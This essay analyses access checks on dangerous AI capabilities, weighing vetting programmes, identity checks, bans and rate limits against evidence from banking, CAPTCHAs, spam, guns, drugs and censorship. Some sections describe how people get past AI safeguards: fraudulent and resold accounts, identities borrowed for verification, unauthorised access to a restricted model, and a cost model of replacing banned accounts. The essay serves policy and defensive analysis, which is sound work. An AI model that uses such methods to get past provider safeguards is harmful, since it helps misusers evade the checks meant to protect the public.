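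How much power developers have depends on the alternatives. If an open-weight model is nearly as good as the guarded one, a rejected defender can use it instead, and the developer controls very little. If the guarded model is far better, rejection is serious for the defender, but misusers who turn to the alternatives also lose a great deal. A critic can't consistently say both that the restrictions are useless because anyone can go elsewhere and that they give developers control over who can defend themselves, though both could be partly true for different tasks. When OpenAI launched its programme, it expected that many providers would soon offer capable models, including open-weight ones (*Trusted access for cyber*).

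OpenAI has also replied to the complaint directly, saying that the objective criteria and automated checks in its April principles were meant to avoid arbitrary decisions about who gets access, and to reach legitimate defenders "large and small". This is better than invitation-only access, because a freelancer who meets a public standard doesn't need to know anyone at the company.

But OpenAI still decides which documents count, which signals make an account look trustworthy and which tiers are open to individuals. An automated check applies those choices consistently, including any mistaken ones, and can be harder to challenge than a human reviewer.

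OpenAI soon made more selective choices as well. On 30 April, about two weeks after publishing the principles, it announced that GPT-5.5-Cyber would go first to "critical cyber defenders". AI Law Wiki's *News-OpenAI-Cyber-Restrictions-2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had criticised Anthropic for the same kind of restriction. OpenAI may have had good reasons to start small with a model built to carry out attacks, but somebody there still had to decide which defenders were critical. Anthropic has moved the other way, from the small group that got Mythos Preview to a programme with public rules, to which outsiders can at least apply.

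### What would make friction legitimate

Somebody has to set the rules for access unless developers release every capability to everyone or to nobody. A government could set them instead of a company, but the government's June order against foreign nationals was much blunter than anything the companies had imposed. Six conditions would answer most of the objections above, whoever sets the rules.

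The burden should be proportional to the danger, as Herley's inequality requires, so that someone who wants to read malware doesn't need the same clearance as someone who wants to attack a power grid. The provider should publish its criteria in enough detail for applicants to predict the result. Willison, an experienced developer, found OpenAI's April announcement "difficult to follow", so less experienced applicants would probably struggle more. The provider should also decide quickly, because approval that comes after an attack is too late to help the defender.

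Rejected applicants should be able to appeal to a person who didn't make the original decision. Detailed explanations could teach forgers what to fix, so the provider could give a general reason, such as an unreadable document or too little evidence of experience, without revealing how it detects fraud. The provider should use data collected for safety only for that purpose and delete it after a stated time. It should also review the rules regularly and drop those that no longer help.

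The table compares the two current cyber programmes with these conditions.

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion to the danger | Mostly met: three tiers, and everyday security work needs no approval | Mostly met: two tiers, but individuals need a hardware key even for defensive work |
| Published criteria | Mostly met: detailed lists of evidence, which still don't guarantee approval | Partly met: the steps are public, but a failed check comes without an explanation |
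| Prompt decisions | Met for Defense Access if the two-day target holds; Red Team Access is running late, and Specialized Access has no target | Not met: no target |
| Appeal | Weak: rejected applicants can reapply after seven days | Weak: a second attempt may be possible, but customer support can't change the result |
| Limited data use | Partly met: retention is for detecting misuse, with some exemptions | Weak: the most permissive models may rule out zero data retention |
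| Periodic review | Informal: new rules in October 2026 | Informal: several revisions since February 2026 |

Both programmes are fairly proportionate, but neither offers a real appeal. Applicants can reapply, but that doesn't correct a mistake in the first decision, and they have to guess what went wrong. The Blue members who lost access because of OpenAI's own technical error also had to reapply. A working appeal process would have restored their access first and asked for any extra evidence afterwards.

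Changing the rules often isn't quite the same as reviewing them. To judge whether a rule is worth keeping, outsiders would need to know how many people applied to each tier, how many the provider turned down and why, how long applicants waited, and how many approved users the provider later caught misusing the model. Publishing these totals would do little to help a forger.

The people who have to follow the rules could also have a formal say in them. For pathogen research, the National Academies' *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) recommended an advisory committee of working scientists to discuss with the government how the regulations worked in practice. An AI developer could set up a similar committee of security testers, software maintainers and incident responders. It should include some people the programme has rejected, since approved members are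 unlikely to notice requirements they met easily.

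## How well checks and limits separate misusers from other users

Published criteria and a proper appeal would make friction fairer, but they wouldn't make it work, because a check filters people only if it turns away a larger share of misusers than of legitimate users. Suppose that 100,000 people apply for access, that 100 of them are misusers, and that a check turns away 90% of the misusers and 5% of everyone else. It stops 90 misusers and 4,995 legitimate users, which may be worthwhile if some of the 90 were planning something terrible. A check that turned away 5% of both groups would stop five misusers and the same 4,995 legitimate users, which is no better than rejecting one applicant in twenty at random.

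### Identity checks at banks and company-formation firms

The closest thing to a controlled test of know-your-customer rules comes from the trade in shell companies, which do no real business but can hold a bank account and hide who owns the money in it. International rules require firms that set up companies to identify the real owner. In 2010–11, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent 7,146 emails to nearly 3,800 of these firms in more than 170 countries and territories. They posed as consultants who wanted a company, asked what identity documents they would need, and randomly varied how risky the customer looked.

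*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared the results with a second round in 2020–21. In 22% of first-round replies, the firm asked for no identification. Most emails got no reply, so a customer would have had to approach about 11 firms, on average, to find one willing to sell an untraceable company. Ten years later the number was 10, although many governments had tightened their rules in the meantime. The pool of firms was different in the second round, so the small decline means little, but the researchers found no sign of improvement.

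For an AI provider, the more worrying result is that firms treated risky customers much like safe ones. Findley, Nielson and Sharman reported in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014) that signs of corruption discouraged some firms from replying, but also made firms less likely to follow the identification rules. An offer to pay extra also reduced compliance.

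Banks were no better at telling risky customers from harmless ones. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) asked the world's internationally connected banks for accounts on behalf of shell companies they had formed for the purpose. Some of the companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. Banks replied, offered their services and properly identified the owners at nearly the same rates for both groups. The amount of money the customer offered also made little difference, which suggests that banks were following routine rather than acting out of greed. In a survey summarised by Nielson (2021), scholars had predicted that banks would be more sensitive to risk.

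The researchers observed only how firms answered emails, and a bank might check more carefully before it opens an account. They also tested whether firms carry out the checks, but not whether a completed check stops anyone. OpenAI's application process avoids one of these failures by automatically asking every individual for identification. Judging the applications is more vulnerable to failure, because a reviewer who reads hundreds of descriptions of "security work" can easily fall into a routine too.

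Enforcement seems to help. In the first round, a customer had to approach more than 25 firms in offshore financial centres to find one that asked for no documents, but only about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues also found that firms in OECD countries were significantly less compliant than firms in developing countries. Rich countries had spent years pressing offshore centres to improve, and had apparently scrutinised their own firms less. Jurisdictions with stricter written rules tended to have better compliance, but the rules accounted for only about 17% of the variation.

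David Lewis, then executive secretary of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international anti-money-laundering standards, said in 2019 that the preventive measures expected of banks had "a 100% failure rate" and that people often just ticked boxes. A massive compliance industry now carries out these measures. Unverified declarations are particularly weak. Findley and colleagues found that the British company register, which required no proof of ownership, listed an owner called Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". An AI provider that asks users to state their intended use but never checks the answers should also expect false ones, though they may be harder to spot.

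Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, draw a more encouraging lesson from banking. Banks verify every customer and payment systems still handle enormous volumes, so they infer that the burden on honest people is tolerable. They expect biologists to tolerate a one-time request through their university too, since they already need approval for grants and laboratory work. That is plausible, but the shell-company experiments suggest banking checks may be easy for honest customers because they are easy for nearly everyone. The university's role is the stronger part of the proposal, because a university could lose its own access if someone it vouched for turned out to be dangerous.

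### Fraudulent and resold AI accounts

AI developers have had trouble limiting how many accounts one group controls. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, although Anthropic doesn't sell access in China. One reseller ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. The three companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation.

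These were well-funded companies that wanted training data, not criminals who wanted an exploit, and Anthropic didn't report how many of the accounts had passed an identity check. But the case shows that a ban achieves little against a group that can replace its accounts. Anthropic's response also burdened honest users, because it tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups.

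Individuals can buy unauthorised access too. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) covers research by the identity company Okta, which found more than half a dozen services advertising such access. One had 881 users and charged 5 to 15% of the official price, and another had an estimated 970 users. Resellers' customers pay much less and don't identify themselves to Anthropic, so friction burdens them less than it does the honest customers who pay Anthropic full price under their own names.

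Buyers take the risk that Anthropic may close the accounts or the seller may substitute a cheaper model, and the seller can read every prompt, including any that reveal plans for a crime. Many buyers probably just want a low price or live where the service isn't available. The Hacker News lists models from Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet lines and OpenAI's Codex, but not Mythos, so the figures aren't evidence that anyone was reselling access to the vetted tiers.

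In Russia, where Claude is officially unavailable, middlemen charge 4,000 to 5,000 roubles (very roughly $50) to get an account verified under someone else's name, according to Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude*. The price is only a rough indication because this is a tabloid report based on a Telegram channel. Buyers can still lose the account. The same wave of checks blocked some Russians who live abroad and pay for Claude, an error that nationality checks are likely to produce.

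Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a short list of approved organisations, but other people still got in. In April 2026, a handful of people from a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They had used the model regularly since, though reportedly not for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) added that they still had access when Bloomberg broke the story, and that Anthropic said it was investigating. The group was apparently just curious, but a criminal group with the same access would have had enough time to do harm. This single incident can't show how often such restrictions fail.

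### Puzzles and charges for computing work

Many websites require visitors to solve a CAPTCHA rather than show documents. A CAPTCHA is a small puzzle, such as reading distorted letters or picking out the photos that contain a bus, that should be easy for people and hard for programs. For *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) paid 1,400 people to solve a total of 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared the results with the fastest published results for programs.

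| Type of puzzle | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Programs: seconds | Programs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick a box (reCAPTCHA) | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| Choose images (reCAPTCHA) | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| Choose images (hCAPTCHA) | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Slide a puzzle piece (Geetest) | 28–30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |

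Programs were more accurate than people wherever the researchers could compare accuracy, and usually faster, which suggests that the puzzles don't keep programs out. The comparison is imperfect because the results for programs come from other studies, and the puzzles may have changed since. For distorted text, the researchers used agreement between participants as a stand-in for accuracy, and people often disagreed only about capital letters.

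The remaining burden falls unevenly on honest users. Solving times rose by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old would take about 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old. In a follow-up with 574 participants, 30% gave up before finishing, although the researchers were paying them. When the puzzles came at the end of forms for creating an account, doubling the pay halved the share who gave up. This fits the worry that misusers with a lot to gain will put up with more than honest users do. But when the task was only puzzles, more people gave up at the higher pay, so the evidence is mixed.

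Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023), in *Dazed & Confused*, studied more than 3,600 people on a real website for 13 months and found that they got faster at the tick-box test with practice. The two papers also describe a long arms race in which programs kept improving and CAPTCHAs became harder for programs and people alike, though people had only practice to help them.

Proof-of-work schemes for email ran into a similar problem. They require the sender's computer to solve a mathematical puzzle before the recipient accepts a message. The short delay hardly matters to someone who writes to a few friends, but it should make sending millions of messages impractical for a spammer. In 2004 Laurie and Clayton, in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be.

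They estimated that a spammer needed to earn about $2 a day from each computer, and that advertisers might pay as much as a tenth of a cent per message. To make spam unprofitable, the puzzle would have to limit each computer to 2,000 messages a day, or one every 43 seconds. That limit was 33 times the roughly 60 genuine emails the average computer sent each day. But spammers could buy machines that solved puzzles up to four times as fast as the ones honest people already owned, so a puzzle hard enough to stop them could limit ordinary computers to about eight times their average use.

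Many spammers used hijacked computers, whose owners would pay for the electricity. If spammers controlled a million of these computers, reducing spam to 1% of normal email would require limiting each one to 250 messages a day, about four times the average for honest senders.

Honest use also varies widely. Laurie and Clayton examined the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that the two daily limits would have blocked 0.62% and 1.56% of them. Hourly limits, which affect people who switch on a computer and send everything at once, would have blocked 5% and 13%. Laurie and Clayton concluded that a workable scheme needs a gap of "many orders of magnitude" between what honest users need and what attackers can manage.

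According to CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure, Cynthia Dwork, who co-invented proof of work in 1992, agreed that hijacked computers made it unusable. The site also describes a fix by Camp and Liu, close to tiered access, that combines proof of work with a reputation for each sender. More than 95% of machines that suddenly start sending email are sending spam, so a scheme that treats new senders with suspicion will rarely inconvenience an honest one.

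### AI agents and application forms

Long forms and repeated applications deter people only while they take a lot of effort to complete. An AI agent can now fill in the form, write a convincing description of the applicant's work and check daily for a reply. Okta has already noticed more automated activity across the internet as organisations deploy agents, according to The Hacker News.

Long application forms stop deterring the weakest misusers once AI agents can fill them in. Suppose a form takes three hours and an applicant's time is worth $50 an hour, so applying costs $150. A small-time fraudster who could make $1,000 with the model, and thinks he has a 2% chance of approval, expects applying to bring in $20, so he doesn't bother. If an agent can complete the form for $1, he applies. An extortion gang with far more to gain would have applied either way.

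Agents that can write applications also help honest applicants, since they reduce an independent researcher's disadvantage against a company with compliance staff. But if applying is easier, more people will apply, and if reviewers can't keep up, everyone will wait longer. A provider could limit the delay by keeping the form short and focusing on facts that an agent can't produce by writing well, for example by confirming a certificate with its issuer. For this reason, Anthropic's preference for evidence it can check independently makes more sense than the length of its forms.

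### Rate limits, bans and scarce identities

Like an email charge, a rate limit separates misusers from other users only if misusers use the service much more. A busy penetration tester might easily need as many sessions as Uren's hacker did, so a cap on sessions would slow both equally.

Bans separate people better, because a misuser's requests are more likely to trigger them. Suppose that each attempt to get dangerous help succeeds with probability p and leads to a ban with probability b, independently. An attempt ends in success, a ban or both with probability p + b − pb, where subtracting pb avoids counting the overlap twice. So the chance that an account succeeds before a ban stops it is p/(p + b − pb), counting a success that also triggers a ban. One success therefore takes on average

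(p + b − pb) / p

accounts. If p is 0.001 and b is 0.02, that is about 21 accounts. The misuser needs 1,000 attempts on average, which takes about 100 days at ten attempts a day if they use one account at a time and replace it immediately after each ban.

The ten-a-day limit determines how long the misuser takes with a given number of accounts, and the ban determines how many accounts the misuser uses up. A group that keeps 20 accounts running at once needs only about five days. Neither measure does much if accounts are plentiful, as the table shows for three values of b. The table holds p at 0.001 and prices an account at either $2 (about what Wybitul gives for a standard identity check) or $50 (the approximate Russian price for a borrowed identity).

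| Chance of a ban per attempt | Average accounts per success | Cost at $2 each | Cost at $50 each | Chance of success with only one identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | $4 | $100 | 50% |
| 2% | 21 | $42 | $1,050 | 4.8% |
| 20% | 201 | $402 | $10,040 | 0.5% |

At a 2% chance of a ban, a gang that expects to make $100,000 won't care whether it pays $42 or $1,050. A misuser who can't get a second identity will fail about 95% of the time. With three identities, they would fail 86% of the time, and with ten, they would fail 61% of the time. A provider therefore gains much more by making a second identity hard to get than by charging more for the first. Raising the fee from $2 to $20 would cost the misuser less than $400 on average, but it would cost 100,000 honest customers $1.8 million in total.

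To limit how many identities a misuser can use, a provider has to recognise banned people who return, including those banned by other providers. Feldman and colleagues propose that companies running biological AI tools share lists of the people and institutions they have banned, so that those users can't simply move to another platform. Requiring a qualification, such as a penetration tester's certificate, also helps, since few people can borrow one repeatedly.

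But mistaken bans are more serious when identities are scarce. Suppose an honest tester sends 50 suspicious-looking requests a day, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting her banned by mistake. Her risk per request is a hundredth of the misuser's 2%, but she makes so many requests that she has a 92% chance of at least one ban over 250 working days. If she could open another account the next morning, a ban would only be annoying. If her one identity is on a shared list, she may lose her livelihood, so a provider that makes identities scarce needs a quick and reliable appeals process.

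The actual value of b may be far below 2%. Even if Anthropic had banned all 24,000 fraudulent accounts in the copying campaigns, it would have issued only about one ban per 670 exchanges, or 0.15%. At that rate and the same p, a misuser would need two or three accounts per success. The comparison is rough because requests for training data look more innocent than requests for an exploit, but Uren's hacker was also able to continue after several warnings.

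The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which is unlikely. Misusers learn from failures, so p may rise with repeated attempts, but a provider that links several accounts to one person can ban them all at once.

Better safeguards lower p. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart, a modern equivalent of the work factor, although the Institute's testers found weaknesses in every system. If p fell 40-fold and b stayed at 2%, the misuser in the example would need about 800 accounts instead of 21, and nearly 11 years instead of 100 days. Even at $50 per identity, each success would then cost $40,000, and ordinary criminals might well look elsewhere.

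### Measuring misuse by tier

To find out whether a check separates misusers from other users, a provider would need to compare how often members of each tier misuse the model. Counting the cases the provider catches would mislead, because it probably watches the higher tiers more closely and so catches more of their misuse. A fairer method would be to have reviewers audit the same number of randomly chosen conversations from every tier, without knowing which tier each came from.

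Misuse is also rare, and the higher tiers are small. If a tier has 5,000 members and the provider finds no misusers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,700, by the statistical "rule of three". Providers would have to pool their figures to learn much about misuse of the most dangerous capabilities.

Providers could test the check much sooner by borrowing the method of the shell-company experiments. A provider could hire testers to submit applications that differ only in signs of risk, such as an employer that doesn't exist or a project that doesn't match the applicant's training, and assign the applications to reviewers at random. If reviewers approve the risky applications almost as often as the sound ones, the check does little to separate them. The same trial could include genuine but unusual applicants, such as freelancers with good records, to measure how many the reviewers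 wrongly reject.

A provider's security team could also gauge how well its checks work by tracking the price of illicit accounts, without waiting for an attack. If a verified account with access to exploit development sells for thousands of dollars while an ordinary one sells for $50, the extra checks are making verified accounts hard to get illicitly. If the two sell for about the same price, the checks mostly burden people who follow the rules.

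## Whether blocked people give up or go elsewhere: evidence from other fields

Researchers can't easily measure whether misusers give up when a check blocks them, because people who plan crimes don't report what they do instead. But governments have made guns, drugs and websites harder to access, often suddenly or in one state before another. Researchers treat these changes as natural experiments. They compare times and places with the new obstacle to those without it, although nobody assigned people to the groups at random.

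### Delays for gun buyers and smaller packs of painkillers

A handgun waiting period is a compulsory delay, typically of two to seven days, between buying a gun and receiving it. Like a waiting period for an AI model, it makes every buyer wait the same time and excludes nobody. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) suggests that the delay could save lives because anger or a suicidal impulse may pass, an opportunity for violence may close, or someone with a bad but temporary motive may decide not to buy a gun at all.

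"Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths" covers every change in American states' waiting periods between 1970 and 2014. It compares the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with the change in other states over the same years. It estimates that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by 17%, or about 36 a year in an average state, and gun suicides by 7 to 11%.

States may pass gun laws because violence is already changing, so Luca and colleagues ran a second test using a law that many states hadn't chosen. The federal Brady Act of 1994 required background checks on handgun sales by licensed dealers, with a five-day wait to allow time for the checks. Nineteen states had a waiting period only because of the Act, which replaced the wait with an instant check in 1998. Gun homicides again fell by 17%, and gun suicides fell by 6%. The researchers controlled separately for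 the effect of the background checks.

Homicides without guns did not change significantly, which suggests that people who had to wait didn't turn to other weapons. The results for suicide were less clear. Some versions of the analysis suggested a partial switch to other means, and the reduction in gun suicides didn't hold up when the researchers allowed each state its own long-term trend.

Later estimates are much less favourable on homicide. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, from 2024, puts the reduction in gun homicides from the fifth year of a waiting period at 1%, with a 95% range from a 13% fall to a 14% rise, which excludes the earlier estimate of a 17% fall. The same analysis gives a 2% fall in gun suicides and a 5% fall in all gun deaths, with an 86% probability that total gun deaths fell. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* cites a review that found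 "moderate evidence" of fewer gun suicides, while *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* describes the evidence on homicide as limited. Luca and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Homicide is the better comparison for AI, since people who misuse it usually mean to harm others, but the studies also disagree most about homicide.

The second example is a British law of September 1998 that reduced the pack sizes of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) sold without a prescription. It aimed to reduce deaths from overdoses, many of which are impulsive. *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2013) projected the trend in deaths in England and Wales before the law forward to 2009 and compared it with the actual deaths. There were 17 fewer deaths per quarter than projected, a reduction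 of 43%, or 765 fewer deaths over 11¼ years. On the more cautious assumption that deaths would have stopped rising without the law, the reduction was 35%.

Hospitals recorded no fall in non-fatal paracetamol overdoses. The law therefore seems to have made overdoses less deadly without making them rarer. A usage cap on an AI model might similarly limit how far a harmful project gets, even if just as many people start one.

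The effect is disputed, though. *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* (Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed, 2007) confirmed that paracetamol deaths dropped when the law came in, but found that deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants fell in much the same way, so fatal poisonings may have been declining anyway. Aspirin is a weak comparison because the government had limited its packs too, but the law didn't apply to antidepressants. *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* (Buckley and Gunnell, 2007) replied that readers might understandably be puzzled, since average annual deaths had fallen from 212 to 154.

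Hawton and colleagues later adjusted for the fall in other poisoning deaths, which was smaller and more gradual, and their estimate hardly changed. But when they dated the change to the start of 1998, when manufacturers had begun to alter the packs, the abrupt drop disappeared and only the downward trend remained. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* also reports no effect in Scotland. The law probably saved lives, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

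Displacement is even harder to measure here. Suicides by all methods fell after the law, which is reassuring, but Hawton and colleagues couldn't estimate how many people had switched to another method. In Morgan and colleagues' study, paracetamol deaths fell by 58 a year, while suicides that didn't involve drugs averaged about 3,650 a year. Even if all 58 people had switched to a non-drug method, those suicides would have risen by only 1.6%, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation.

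The government restricted aspirin to prevent people from switching to it. An AI developer that adds an identity check on its own can't do the equivalent, because it doesn't control the next-best model. Several developers could come closer by adopting similar checks at the same time.

### Drugs whose makers or users found substitutes

In mid-1995 the US government acted against suppliers of methamphetamine precursors, the chemicals used to make the drug. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, drug treatment admissions by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. The action had such a large effect because a few distributors controlled much of the trade in precursors.

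The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and drug arrests were nearly back to their old levels after 18 months. If the fall in hospital admissions had faded evenly over those 18 months, the action would have prevented about as many admissions as normally occur in four and a half months. There was no good evidence that property or violent crime fell substantially, even while the drug was scarce. A separate quarterly price series shows no increase in 1995, so the price spike is less certain than the fall in admissions.

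Methamphetamine producers apparently found other ingredients, so users didn't have to find another drug. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, distinguish this response by producers from that of consumers, who may switch to a different drug. The reseller that replaced each Claude account Anthropic banned responded as a producer, and its customers may hardly have noticed the bans.

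Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied later American laws that made methamphetamine precursors available only on prescription. They concluded that such laws can reduce the number of small domestic laboratories, but found no evidence that they affected the drug's price. Production may have moved out of state. After the Czech government regulated precursors, organised crime groups and foreign nationals became more involved in a market that small producers had dominated, and overall arrests did not change, according to *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*.

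Similarly, if identity checks for AI accounts become too difficult for individual misusers, they could buy verified accounts from professional sellers instead. The provider would then see fewer suspicious applications and might conclude that misuse had fallen.

The reformulation of OxyContin, a prescription painkiller, is a clearer test of whether users switch. In 2010 its manufacturer replaced the pill with a version much harder to misuse in the most dangerous ways. Patients who took it as prescribed got the same pain relief. The change separated misusers from legitimate users far better than any identity check, because nearly all the burden fell on the misusers.

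Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. Over the same period, heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. Alpert and colleagues compared states, because a national before-and-after comparison can't show that the fall in misuse caused the rise in deaths. If the new pill had pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in the states where OxyContin misuse had been most common.

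After OxyContin was reformulated in 2010 to make it harder to misuse, some people who had misused it switched to heroin. Before then, heroin deaths had nearly the same level and trend in states with high and low rates of OxyContin misuse. Afterwards, they rose faster in the states with more misuse. Each percentage point by which the new pill reduced OxyContin misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Alpert and colleagues estimated that the reformulation could explain up to 80% of the rise in heroin deaths by 2013, and that it had no net effect on total overdose deaths.

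They also cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users by Cicero and Ellis. A third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, mostly heroin, and only 3% had stopped misusing drugs altogether. So in the earlier harm calculation, s, the share of leavers who switch, would be about 0.92. A substitute 9% more harmful than the original would then cancel the whole benefit, unless the original was already under some control. However, Cicero and Ellis recruited people in treatment for addiction, and less dependent users may have stopped misusing drugs more readily.

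Other researchers doubt that the new pill was the main cause. A review by Compton and colleagues pointed out that heroin use had begun to rise before 2010. Alpert and colleagues also saw heroin deaths rise slightly from 2007, but replied that this doesn't explain why the trend changed so sharply in 2010. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* describes the wider evidence on whether restrictions caused the switch as limited and mixed. Efforts to reduce prescribing came around the same time, and *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* suggests these may also have pushed people with untreated addiction towards heroin and fentanyl.

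Alpert and colleagues tested for this. Their result held when they controlled for other state drug policies and when they excluded Florida, which had cracked down on clinics that overprescribed opioids. The rise in heroin deaths was also linked to earlier misuse of OxyContin, but not to misuse of painkillers in general. The 80% figure may be too high, but the evidence for substantial displacement is good.

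### Online blocks that take minutes to avoid

*Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) counts 25 American states with active age-verification laws in January 2026. Most of these laws require pornographic websites to check that visitors are adults, for example by asking for an ID. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's law 6–3 in June 2025. The checks resemble an AI provider's identity check, and visitors have ready alternatives, such as going to a site that ignores the law or using a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in another state or country. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) says that a VPN can often get round the restrictions easily.

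Some suppliers also left. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) records that Aylo, which operates Pornhub, blocked access to its sites in several states instead of checking ages, and cites a February 2026 news report that counted 23 states where Pornhub was unavailable. Adults in those states can't use the site even if they are willing to show an ID, so the law has in effect turned friction into a ban. Sites that ignore the law have also lost a large competitor.

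It is hard to tell how many visitors moved to such sites. A rise in VPN searches would show interest, but it wouldn't show whether the searchers were teenagers or adults who didn't want to upload a passport, or how many people gave up without searching.

*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* also warns that if VPNs make age checks ineffective, lawmakers will be tempted to ban VPNs, which many companies need so that employees can reach their systems. Lawmakers in some places are already discussing such bans. Friction on hosted AI models could create similar pressure to restrict open-weight models, including for the many people who use them harmlessly.

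China's internet censorship shows that people don't always use an easy way round a block. For years the government has blocked foreign sites such as Twitter and Facebook, which people in China can reach through a VPN. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) studied what happens when this obstacle is removed. According to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a Stanford summary of the experiment, they randomly gave some of 1,400 university students in Beijing access to the uncensored internet. They followed the students for 18 months.

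Free access alone didn't lead the students to look for politically sensitive information, but temporary encouragement did, and the students who received it kept reading such material after it ended. Yang told the American Economic Association that discussions of censorship had concentrated on supply and neglected demand, and added, "We need to tell people where to look." The students were therefore uninterested partly because they were unfamiliar with the material, and encouragement could change that.

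The block on Instagram had a very different result. Millions of people were already using the service when China blocked it on 29 September 2014. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, found that the block drove many of them to evade the censorship. According to a summary of the figures by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, one VPN app rose from 1,229th to 6th among iPhone downloads in China in a day, and about 53% of active Instagram users, an estimated 8 to 16 million people, kept using the service after the block.

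The VPN also gave them access to everything else the government had blocked. Hobbs and Roberts found that people who had shown no interest in politics began to discuss the protests then under way and to engage with activists. These people could have used a VPN before, according to an interview published by the Open Technology Fund, but had no reason to until they lost something they used every day.

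Even so, up to 47% of active users may have given up Instagram, although they could have got round the block with a download. Roberts told Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, that most internet users are impatient, so a slight difference in convenience can have a big effect on what they read. But *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that people became more willing to get round the same long-standing blocks when a crisis made them urgently want information.

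### What makes displacement large or small

The table compares the cases on the features that seem to matter most. The entries for motive are judgements, since none of the studies measured motive directly.

| Measure | Motive | Closest substitute | Onset | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handgun waiting periods | Often brief | Other weapons | Known to buyers in advance | None detected for homicide, possibly some for suicide |
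| Paracetamol pack limits | Often brief | Aspirin, which the law also limited | Gradual | Too small a group to measure |
| Action against precursor suppliers | Lasting: profit and addiction | Other ingredients and suppliers | Sudden | Nearly complete after 18 months |
| OxyContin reformulation | Lasting: addiction | Heroin | Sudden | Large |
| Age checks on websites | Recurring | Sites that ignore the law; VPNs | New law in each state | Easy, but uncertain in size |
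| Blocks on foreign news in China | Weak for most people | VPNs | Long-standing | Small |
| Block on Instagram in China | Strong habit | VPNs | Sudden | About half of active users |

The effect of a delay depends mostly on how long the motive lasts. Suppose an angry person's wish to do harm halves every day. After a five-day wait, about 3% of it is left, compared with 99% if it took a year to halve. For the same reason, pack limits do little for people who repeatedly harm themselves. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, an Australian study from 2026, supports smaller packs for impulsive overdoses but predicts that they will do little about repetition, for which it recommends follow-up care.

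To replace what was blocked, a substitute has to have a similar effect and be easy and quick to get. Heroin had a similar effect to OxyContin and was available in many of the places where people had misused the pill. A VPN restored access to the same Instagram. A delay gives people time to calm down only if the alternative also takes time. A five-day wait for a gun would have achieved nothing if the buyer could have bought an equally deadly weapon next door right away.

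The comparison between news and Instagram suggests that taking away something people already use is riskier than never having offered it. When a provider withdraws a capability after release, thousands of regular users have a reason to set up an alternative in the same week, whereas people who never had the capability have no routine to restore. Some people who install a model without safeguards to finish a harmless task will still have it if they later want something dangerous, much as Chinese users who bought a VPN to see photographs discovered political news through it. A provider can reduce this risk by announcing new checks early and verifying regular customers before the rules change.

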